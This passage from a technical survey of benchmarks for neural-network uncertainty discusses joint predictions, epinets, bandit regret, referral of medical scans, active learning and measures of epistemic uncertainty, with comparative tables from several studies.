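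The studies disagree about deep ensembles, which came second on metacorrelation but were no better than a single network on the testbed. The measures may explain some of this. If the disagreements between members all shrank to a tenth of their size, the correlations between function values would stay the same, and so would the metacorrelation. The testbed's joint loss would get worse, because an ensemble whose members hardly disagree treats labels as almost independent. A deep ensemble could thus capture which errors occur together while badly underestimating their size. The studies also differ in network size and kind of problem, and no one has separated these causes.

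### Epistemic neural networks

Prior functions normally require a whole ensemble. In *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021), Osband and colleagues proposed a cheaper design, the epinet, a small network attached to a large one that may already have been trained:

f(x, z) = μ(x) + g(φ(x), z) + p(x, z)

Here μ is the large network, φ(x) its internal features for input x, g the small trainable network, and p a fixed prior function. The index z is a random vector, and each value of z acts as one ensemble member. The large network runs once per input, and sampling a thousand values of z then requires running only g and p. Training g does not change the large network's features.

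Training uses the ordinary loss on one label at a time. The method can still predict labels jointly because the dependence between them comes from p, and training removes that dependence only where the data contradict it. Osband and colleagues prove that a linear epinet trained this way, with randomly perturbed labels, approaches the exact posterior as z gets longer. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024), which proposes training on pairs of labels instead, points out that the proof assumes data of a specific known form.

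On ImageNet, the epinet used an index of 30 numbers and a prior that included 30 small convolutional networks that took the image as input. The researchers compared it with ensembles of up to 100 ResNet-50s. Adding an epinet hardly changed the classification error or the marginal loss, but it had a much lower joint loss on dyadic batches of ten than the ensemble of 100, with fewer weights than two ResNets. Training 100 networks for 90 epochs each takes 9,000 epochs, while the epinet needed 9 on top of the 90 for a single network. Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were similar.

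They also tested four methods from the Uncertainty Baselines library, tuning each to minimize joint loss while keeping its marginal loss no worse than the published figure. None matched the epinet. SNGP did worse than an ensemble of ten networks, and dropout with ten passes did worse than an ensemble that used the same amount of computation for prediction. The heteroscedastic method was the best of the four and came close to the ensemble of 100 networks.

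There are reasons to discount the size of the epinet's lead. The ImageNet ensembles had no prior functions, which had made the difference between success and failure for ensembles on the testbed. The comparison therefore combines the benefit of prior functions with the benefit of cheap sampling. (On the testbed, where the researchers did include ensembles with prior functions, the epinet still offered a better trade-off between loss and computation.)

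A repeated photograph is like the trick coin, because every copy has the same label. The dyadic score on photographs therefore improves a great deal when individual networks are confident and disagree with each other. This probably explains why dividing the epinet's outputs by a temperature below 1, which makes each sampled network more confident, improved the joint loss much more than the marginal loss.

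With only one label per photograph, the score may also fail to distinguish noise in the labels from ignorance about the right function. The heteroscedastic method was designed to model only the noise, but its mathematical form is a special case of an epinet, and it scored nearly as well as 100 separately trained networks.

The epinet was also sensitive to its prior scale. On ImageNet, joint and marginal scores worsened quickly when the scale became too large. Users would have to tune the scale for new data, and a marginal validation score is a poor guide for doing so.

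### Tests by other groups

Most of this evidence comes from one team at DeepMind, which developed the theory, built the testbed and introduced dyadic sampling. The team also invented three of the methods that do best on the testbed (ensembles with prior functions, hypermodels and epinets). It published its code and ran serious hyperparameter searches for the rival methods, and the method that did best on the original testbed, stochastic-gradient MCMC, was not its own. Still, independent tests would be more informative than further tests by the same team.

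The closest thing to one is *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues, 2025), from the drug discovery company Terray Therapeutics. It compared epinets that differed mainly in their prior function. One used a simple linear prior, another a prior built from random waves, and a third a prior network first trained to imitate samples from a Gaussian process. The test functions had between 1 and 64 inputs.

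The three versions had similar marginal loss. On dyadic batches with slightly altered copies, the pretrained one was the best and the linear prior was clearly worse than the other two. This result comes from outside DeepMind and supports the central claim in regression instead of classification. But the test functions came from the same kind of Gaussian process that the pretrained network had learned to imitate, so the best method again had a prior that matched the generator. The comparison also included no deep ensemble.

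The order was the same in a simulated search for potent drug molecules. After 50 rounds of 25 molecules, the ten best molecules found had an average normalised potency of 0.913 with the pretrained prior, 0.904 with random waves and 0.897 with the linear prior, against 0.869 for a single network that always chose the molecules it predicted to be most potent. However, about 70% of the 46,000 candidates were artificial decoys whose potencies came from a Gaussian process with settings similar to those used in pretraining, so this test also favoured the pretrained prior.

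Engineers have also used epinets without testing the original claims about them. *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (2024) describes how Meta added one to a system that recommends new content. The paper cites earlier work for the claim that epinets match ensembles of hundreds of networks.

More recent work examines whether a model's predictions remain consistent with one another when it retrains on new data instead of reweighting its members. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar et al., 2026) calls a procedure coherent if its current prediction equals the average of the predictions it expects to make after an update. Suppose a model gives a label a probability of 0.5 and is about to see a neighbouring label that it considers equally likely to be 0 or 1. If retraining would move its prediction to 0.4 in one case and 0.8 in the other, the average is 0.6 rather than 0.5,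 so the model is incoherent.

They also studied several formulas for choosing new data that are equivalent under exact Bayesian updating. Under every approximate model they tried, these formulas picked different data in a substantial share of decisions. The resulting loss in performance depended mainly on the accuracy of the model's predictions. A model's joint prediction, computed from its members, can therefore be accurate without describing what the model will predict after retraining.

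## Tasks that use the uncertainty

Some benchmarks pass a model's uncertainty to a decision rule and score the result, such as a player's winnings or the number of scans a hospital misreads. The score shows whether the uncertainty is useful for one task under one rule, but it also depends on the model's accuracy and how well the rule suits the task. If the model keeps learning during the task, the score also depends on whether its training settings still work as the data grow.

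### Bandits

Regret in a bandit problem is the total expected payoff lost compared with always taking the best action. Most bandit benchmarks of neural networks choose actions by Thompson sampling, which for an ensemble has three steps per round:

1. Pick one member of the ensemble at random.
2. Take the action that this member rates highest.
3. Add the payoff to the training data and update every member.

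Suppose all ten members of an ensemble expect a familiar action to pay 0.6. Three of them expect an untried action to pay 0.9, and the other seven expect 0.2. The average for the untried action is 0.41, so a player who relied on averages would never try it. Thompson sampling, which follows one randomly chosen member each round, tries it in about three rounds out of ten until new data change the members' predictions. If all ten members expected 0.41, Thompson sampling would never try it either, even if it paid 0.9.

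Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, used this rule to compare many methods, including Bayes by Backprop, MC dropout, stochastic-gradient MCMC, ensembles trained on resampled data, Gaussian processes and linear models. They tested the methods on contextual bandits, in which the player sees a description of the situation before each choice, and built most of these problems from ordinary datasets. In one problem, the player sees the features of a mushroom and decides whether to eat it. Eating a safe mushroom earns a reward of 5, eating a poisonous one earns 5 or −35 with equal probability, and declining earns 0.

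They also designed an artificial problem, the wheel, to test exploration. The contexts are points spread evenly over a disc of radius 1. One of five actions always gives a reward of about 1.2. The other four give about 1.0, except in a thin outer ring, where one of them gives about 50. Which one depends on the quarter of the disc. If the ring starts at radius 0.99, it contains 2% of the points. A player who always takes the safe action averages 1.2 per round, when 2.17 was possible, and never collects the data that would show the larger reward.

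Many methods that had done well in supervised learning did badly on these bandit problems. Riquelme and colleagues blame uncertainty estimates that converge slowly. A variational network in a supervised benchmark can train until its error bars settle, but in a bandit problem it has to act before then, and each bad choice affects which data it sees next. The neural linear model, which Ober and Rasmussen later tested on the UCI tables, was among the more reliable methods. It does exact regression on the network's features, so its error bars fully reflect every payoff even when the features are out of date.

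Wang and colleagues, who studied correlations between predictions in regression, list this benchmark as a test of marginal uncertainty. But Thompson sampling compares actions within one sampled network, so it also depends on how the predictions for different actions vary together. If the predicted payoffs of two actions always rise and fall by the same amount, Thompson sampling always chooses the action with the higher average predicted payoff, but if they vary independently, it sometimes chooses the other.

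### Regret and the joint loss

Osband and colleagues used the random networks of their Neural Testbed to find out which supervised score predicts regret. In their largest bandit problem, the actions were 1,000 random points with 50 coordinates each. Each action gave a reward of 1 or 0, and a hidden random network set the probability of a 1. They ran each method for 50,000 steps and averaged its regret over 20 random seeds. They left out stochastic-gradient MCMC, the best method on joint predictions, because running it online would have taken several orders of magnitude more computation.

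They then repeated everything with ten random initialisations and correlated each method's total regret with its losses on the original two-input problems. Regret correlated strongly with the order-10 loss but not significantly with the order-1 loss. The same was true in smaller problems with 40 and 200 actions. The pattern of regret across methods also stayed similar when they changed the activation function or the width of the hidden network.

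This is the most direct evidence that joint predictions matter for decisions, but there is reason to discount it because the six remaining methods had nearly identical order-1 losses, which left almost no variation for regret to correlate with. The experiment therefore shows that marginal scores could not separate these six methods, but not whether a method with much worse marginal predictions would explore equally well.

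The six methods fall into two groups by order-10 loss, with four in one and two in the other. Repeating each method ten times adds points to the plot, but there are still only six methods, and any other difference between the two groups would also correlate with regret. One such difference is that the two better methods have prior functions resembling the process that generates the payoffs. The researchers had also tuned every method partly on the order-10 loss.

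For online learning, Osband and colleagues started with the regularisation strength they had tuned for each method on fixed datasets, then reduced it in proportion to 1/t as the data grew, where t is the number of steps so far. A method could therefore have high regret because this schedule suited it badly. They acknowledge that Thompson sampling may add confounding factors, and a different rule for choosing actions might have ranked the methods differently.

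### Referring uncertain scans to a doctor

Medical screening offers a decision that is easier to score. A network classifies every scan, and a doctor reviews the ones with the most uncertain predictions. Filos, Farquhar and colleagues built a benchmark around this procedure in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019). The networks had to classify whether each eye had at least moderate diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The benchmark used 35,126 photographs of retinas for training and validation and 53,576 for testing, and about 19% of the test images showed at least moderate disease.

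The researchers measured uncertainty by the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is highest when the predicted probability of disease is 0.5. They trained nine networks per method, each with about 2.5 million parameters. They also tested the networks on images from India, taken with different equipment on a different population. The next table gives accuracy on all the scans, accuracy on the half that remain after referral, and how many of the network's mistakes were in the referred half, which is calculated from the first two figures.

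| Method | Accuracy, all scans | Accuracy, half referred | Mistakes referred | Indian images, all scans | Indian images, half referred | Mistakes referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 85.3% | 92.4% | 74% | 79.4% | 87.1% | 69% |
| MC dropout | 84.5% | 91.3% | 72% | 78.6% | 84.1% | 63% |
| Deep ensemble | 84.6% | 89.9% | 67% | 78.8% | 84.3% | 63% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 84.3% | 88.1% | 62% | 77.2% | 81.1% | 59% |
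| Single network | 84.2% | 86.1% | 56% | 76.5% | 77.5% | 52% |
| Random referral | 84.2% | 84.8% | 52% | 76.9% | 76.9% | 50% |

The methods are almost equally accurate on the full test set, so the differences after referral come mostly from the uncertainty estimates. MC dropout and the single network use the same trained weights, so differences in training don't affect their comparison. Averaging 100 random passes raised the share of mistakes referred from 56% to 72%. On the Indian images, the single network's referrals were hardly better than random.

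The referral rule weights all mistakes equally. A patient with a predicted risk of 0.1 has the same entropy as one with a risk of 0.9, although wrongly sending the first patient home is worse than wrongly calling the second back. Britain's National Health Service recommends detecting at least 85% of cases while clearing at least 80% of healthy eyes, and a rule built around that target might favour different methods. The baseline for accuracy is also high, since calling every eye healthy would be right 81% of the time.

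Band and colleagues (2021) extended this work in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*. They tried 400 hyperparameter configurations and ran at least six seeds for each result. They kept the Indian images as one test of distribution shift and added a second, in which the networks train on eyes with at most moderate disease and the shifted test images show more advanced disease. The Indian images differ in both camera and population, so a drop in accuracy on them could come from either or both, whereas the second test changes only the severity of the disease.

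### A disputed clash with the UCI rankings

Filos and colleagues use their results to warn against relying on the small UCI tables. They cite a 2016 comparison in which mean-field inference had an average rank of 7.5 across those tables and MC dropout came second to last with 12.1. On the retinal images, dropout did better than mean-field inference at every referral rate, so they suggest that some methods have overfitted their uncertainty estimates to the small tables.

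In the paper's own table of UCI scores, mean-field inference has the worst log-likelihood of three methods on seven of nine datasets and the best only on Energy. This agrees with the results on the retinal images, so the table does not support the contrast.

Those scores also look unreliable. On Power, mean-field inference has an RMSE of 4.02, the same as dropout's, so a constant error bar would give an NLL of 2.81, but the table lists 7.54. On Wine, the table lists an NLL of 3.15, while Foong and colleagues got 0.96 with the same kind of approximation. The noise level was probably badly wrong. Published UCI results for mean-field inference disagree so much that only some of them conflict with the retinal results.

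The retinal ranking is more certain for accuracy than for AUC, the other main score. With half the scans referred, AUC was 87.8 ± 1.1 for dropout and 86.6 ± 1.1 for mean-field inference, a small gap given the error bars.

### Choosing which labels to collect

When the same method chooses the examples in active learning and learns from them, its accuracy reflects both how well it chooses and how well it learns from any data. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues had different models choose the data but used the same Gaussian process for the final predictions. When they tried several predictors, the selectors with the most accurate uncertainty gave the best results, whichever model made the predictions. Predictors gained no special advantage from data they had selected themselves.

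Kirsch and colleagues propose a version of active learning that is a harder test of joint predictions. The researcher duplicates the pool of unlabelled examples, or lets a model select the same example repeatedly. A model without good joint predictions will keep selecting copies of the same uncertain example.

Kirsch and colleagues' other proposal tests how well a model learns when its sampled networks are reweighted instead of retrained. It compares the reweighted model with one retrained on the same labels. With exact Bayesian inference, the two would give identical predictions. They suggest using labels that active learning picked, because these should change the model most.

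The experiment used MNIST and MC dropout. The model started with 20 labelled images and received five more at a time, and the results were averaged over the training set sizes. The table gives the change relative to a model that ignores the new labels.

| Order of the images | NLL, reweighted | Accuracy, reweighted | NLL, retrained | Accuracy, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen to be informative | +0.16 | −5.7 points | −0.062 | +2.0 points |
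| Random | 0.00 | 0.0 points | −0.075 | +1.8 points |

Retraining helped with both random and informative images. Reweighting had no effect with random images, and with informative ones it did worse than ignoring the new labels, even though each update used 10,000 sampled networks.

For example, suppose one of 10,000 networks gives each of the five new labels a probability of 0.9 and the others give each a probability of 0.1. The first network's weight is then 9⁵ = 59,049 times that of any other, or 86% of the total. The model's predictions now come mostly from one network, which predicted five labels well but may be poor at everything else. Kirsch and colleagues suspect that sampling cannot cover the space of weights in large networks, and they expect deep ensembles to run out of useful members even sooner.

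The evidence is preliminary because it covers one method on one easy dataset, but it is relevant to how useful joint scores are. A good joint NLL on batches of ten indicates that reweighting will work for about ten labels drawn the same way, whereas active learning deliberately seeks more surprising labels.

### Whether the tasks agree

If these tasks all measured the quality of uncertainty, they should rank methods alike. In July 2026, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* with 14 methods, on tasks that included out-of-distribution detection, active learning and selective prediction. Out-of-distribution detection checks whether a model is less certain about images from an unfamiliar dataset than about familiar ones.

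They added a test that needs images labelled by many people. If p is the distribution of the annotators' labels for an image and q is the model's prediction, the expected NLL is

H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The entropy H(p) is noise that no model can avoid. The second term is the excess loss over the best possible prediction. Paplhám and colleagues call it regret, but it is not the regret used in bandit problems. If 90% of annotators see a cat and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.55, the excess loss is 0.29 nats. A good estimate of epistemic uncertainty should be high where the excess loss is high. To test this, Paplhám and colleagues remove images in order of estimated uncertainty and track the average excess loss of the rest. They rescale the result so that 0 means a perfect order and 1 a random one.

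On CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the rankings were very different. The table gives each method's rank among the 14. The unfamiliar images come from the related dataset CIFAR-100.

| Method | Accuracy | Unfamiliar images | Active learning | Selective prediction | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| DDU | 2 | 2 | 13 | 5 | 5 |
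| MC dropout, rate 0.1 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Laplace, last layer | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Evidential network | 12 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| SWAG | 13 | 11 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 14 | 9 | 14 | 3 | 4 |

DDU estimates how common an image's internal features were in training, and an evidential network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. Across all 14 methods, the ranking by excess loss had a rank correlation of 0.18 with both the ranking on detecting CIFAR-100 images and the ranking on active learning. Chance variation between runs cannot explain these low correlations, because the excess-loss rankings from two seeds correlated at 0.93.

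Methods rank differently across tasks because each task has a different ideal score. For detecting unfamiliar images, the best possible score is the image's probability density under the new source divided by its density under the training source. This ratio doesn't depend on labels, so it is unsurprising that DDU does well on that task. A model can also classify familiar images accurately but fail to detect unfamiliar ones. NatPN was 94.7% accurate, but the probability that it was less certain about a CIFAR-100 image than about a CIFAR-10 image was only 0.26, when guessing would give 0.5.

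In active learning, the ideal score for an input is how much labelling it would improve the retrained model across all inputs. Excess loss at a single input is a poor guide to this, because the input may be unlike any the model is later used on. Paplhám and colleagues tested excess loss as a score by using its true value, which is unavailable in practice, to choose which inputs to label. On seven image datasets with repeated labels, the median result was slightly worse than choosing at random. On a dataset of faces labelled with apparent age, it beat random choice by 2.8% or 7.5%, depending on the kind of training labels. Ordinary scores, such as the entropy of the model's prediction, generally worked better than true excess loss in both settings. A method can therefore do well at active learning even if its scores are poor estimates of excess loss.

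The excess-loss ranking also has weaknesses, because rescaling removes the size of the errors and leaves only their order. The evidential network ranks first on the rescaled score, but before rescaling it has the largest excess loss of all 14 methods, 0.81 compared with 0.11 for SWAG. The three least accurate methods are all among the top four. Someone choosing a classifier would need both versions of the score.

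The reference is imperfect as well. With 50 annotators, a label that 2% of people would choose has a 36% chance of never appearing, in which case its estimated probability is zero. The excess loss also includes errors the network would make even with unlimited data, so it measures more than uncertainty about the weights.

### Telling noise from ignorance

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested whether methods can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. They compared 19 methods on out-of-distribution detection, selective prediction, calibration and the estimation of label noise, and found that different estimators were best at different tasks. Paired estimates meant to capture aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations of at least 0.78, and they concluded that each pair measured a single notion of uncertainty.

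The two estimates are likely to be highly correlated when they come from the same set of predictions. If every network gives a picture's top label a probability of 0.99, each prediction has low entropy and the networks barely disagree, so both estimates are low. Near the boundary between two classes, the networks are usually unsure and also disagree, so both estimates are high. Most test images are easy, which makes the two rankings more similar.

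Paplhám and colleagues object that the true quantities may also be correlated. On CIFAR-10H, the noise in the human labels and the networks' excess loss had a rank correlation of 0.87, because networks make most of their errors on pictures that people also find ambiguous. Estimates could therefore be just as correlated and still be accurate.

Separation matters when someone has to limit both total loss and excess loss. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best rule is then to reject inputs with the highest values of

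(1 − λ) × noise + λ × excess loss

where λ lies between ½ and 1. Suppose people split evenly over one picture and the model predicts exactly that split. The noise is 0.69 nats and the excess loss is 0. On another picture everyone sees a cat, but the model gives "cat" only 0.55, so the noise is 0 and the excess loss is 0.60. At λ = ½, which corresponds to selective prediction, the rule rejects the first picture before the second. Above λ = 0.54, the order reverses.

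On most of the datasets, the order hardly depends on λ, so they cannot be used to test whether separate estimates help. The exceptions are a dataset of pigs and one of tree species. On these, the best combination of a method's two estimates was typically only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal, respectively, than the better estimate alone. The remaining gaps were 0.40 and 0.28, on a scale where 0 is ideal and 1 is random. The correlation that Mucsányi and colleagues measured does not prove their conclusion, but current methods seem to separate the two kinds of uncertainty poorly where this can be checked.

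### One set of predictions, six numbers

Every task also needs a formula that turns several networks' predictions into one number. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much the choice of formula matters. They represented the predictions of six kinds of model, including deep ensembles, MC dropout and variational inference, in two ways. The distribution-based version treats the predictions as equally likely samples. The set-based version keeps only the lowest and highest probability for each label and allows every distribution within those limits.

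For example, if three networks give a label probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the set allows any probability from 0.5 to 0.9. Adding twenty more networks at 0.6 would leave that range unchanged but greatly reduce the spread of the samples.

They computed three measures from each version. The table gives averages over ten runs of each of the six kinds of model, trained on CIFAR-10. The selective prediction score is accuracy averaged over all rejection rates. The other columns give the probability that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one.

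| Measure | Version | Selective prediction | House numbers | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Distribution | 0.981 | 0.766 | 0.864 |
| Label-wise variance | Distribution | 0.982 | 0.769 | 0.847 |
| Wasserstein distance | Distribution | 0.982 | 0.817 | 0.873 |
| Generalised Hartley | Set | 0.982 | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | Set | 0.982 | 0.804 | 0.863 |
| Entropy difference | Set | 0.976 | 0.780 | 0.874 |

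The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predictions lie from a central one, did best on selective prediction in the statistical tests. The generalised Hartley measure, which summarises the imprecision of the set over all groups of labels, did best at detecting unfamiliar images. However, it requires a sum over every subset of the labels, which has 1,024 terms for ten labels and far too many to compute for ImageNet's thousand.

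On house numbers, changing the measure raised the score from 0.766 to 0.830 with the same networks. Many papers rank methods by mutual information alone, the entropy-based split described at the start, so part of their rankings may reflect how well that formula suits each method.

The entropy difference did badly on most of the tests, partly because it can stay the same when the set of possible probabilities gets wider. With two labels, if the probability of the first can be anything from 0.5 to 1, the entropy ranges from 0 to 1 bit, a difference of 1 bit. If the probability can be anything from 0 to 1, a range twice as wide, the difference is still 1 bit.

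The researchers say that detecting unfamiliar images reveals differences between the two versions more readily than selective prediction does. This holds for the spreads in the table, because the networks are already so accurate that rejecting a few more images changes little. But the argument of Paplhám and colleagues applies here too. A measure can be better at separating two sources of images without being better at identifying the classifier's errors.

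The set-based measures also depend on the number of networks, because the range between the lowest and highest probability never shrinks as networks are added. The experiments used four or five members for the ensembles but ten passes for dropout and variational inference. This difference does not affect the comparison of measures within one kind of model, but it would distort a comparison between models, because dropout's extra samples would tend to widen its sets.
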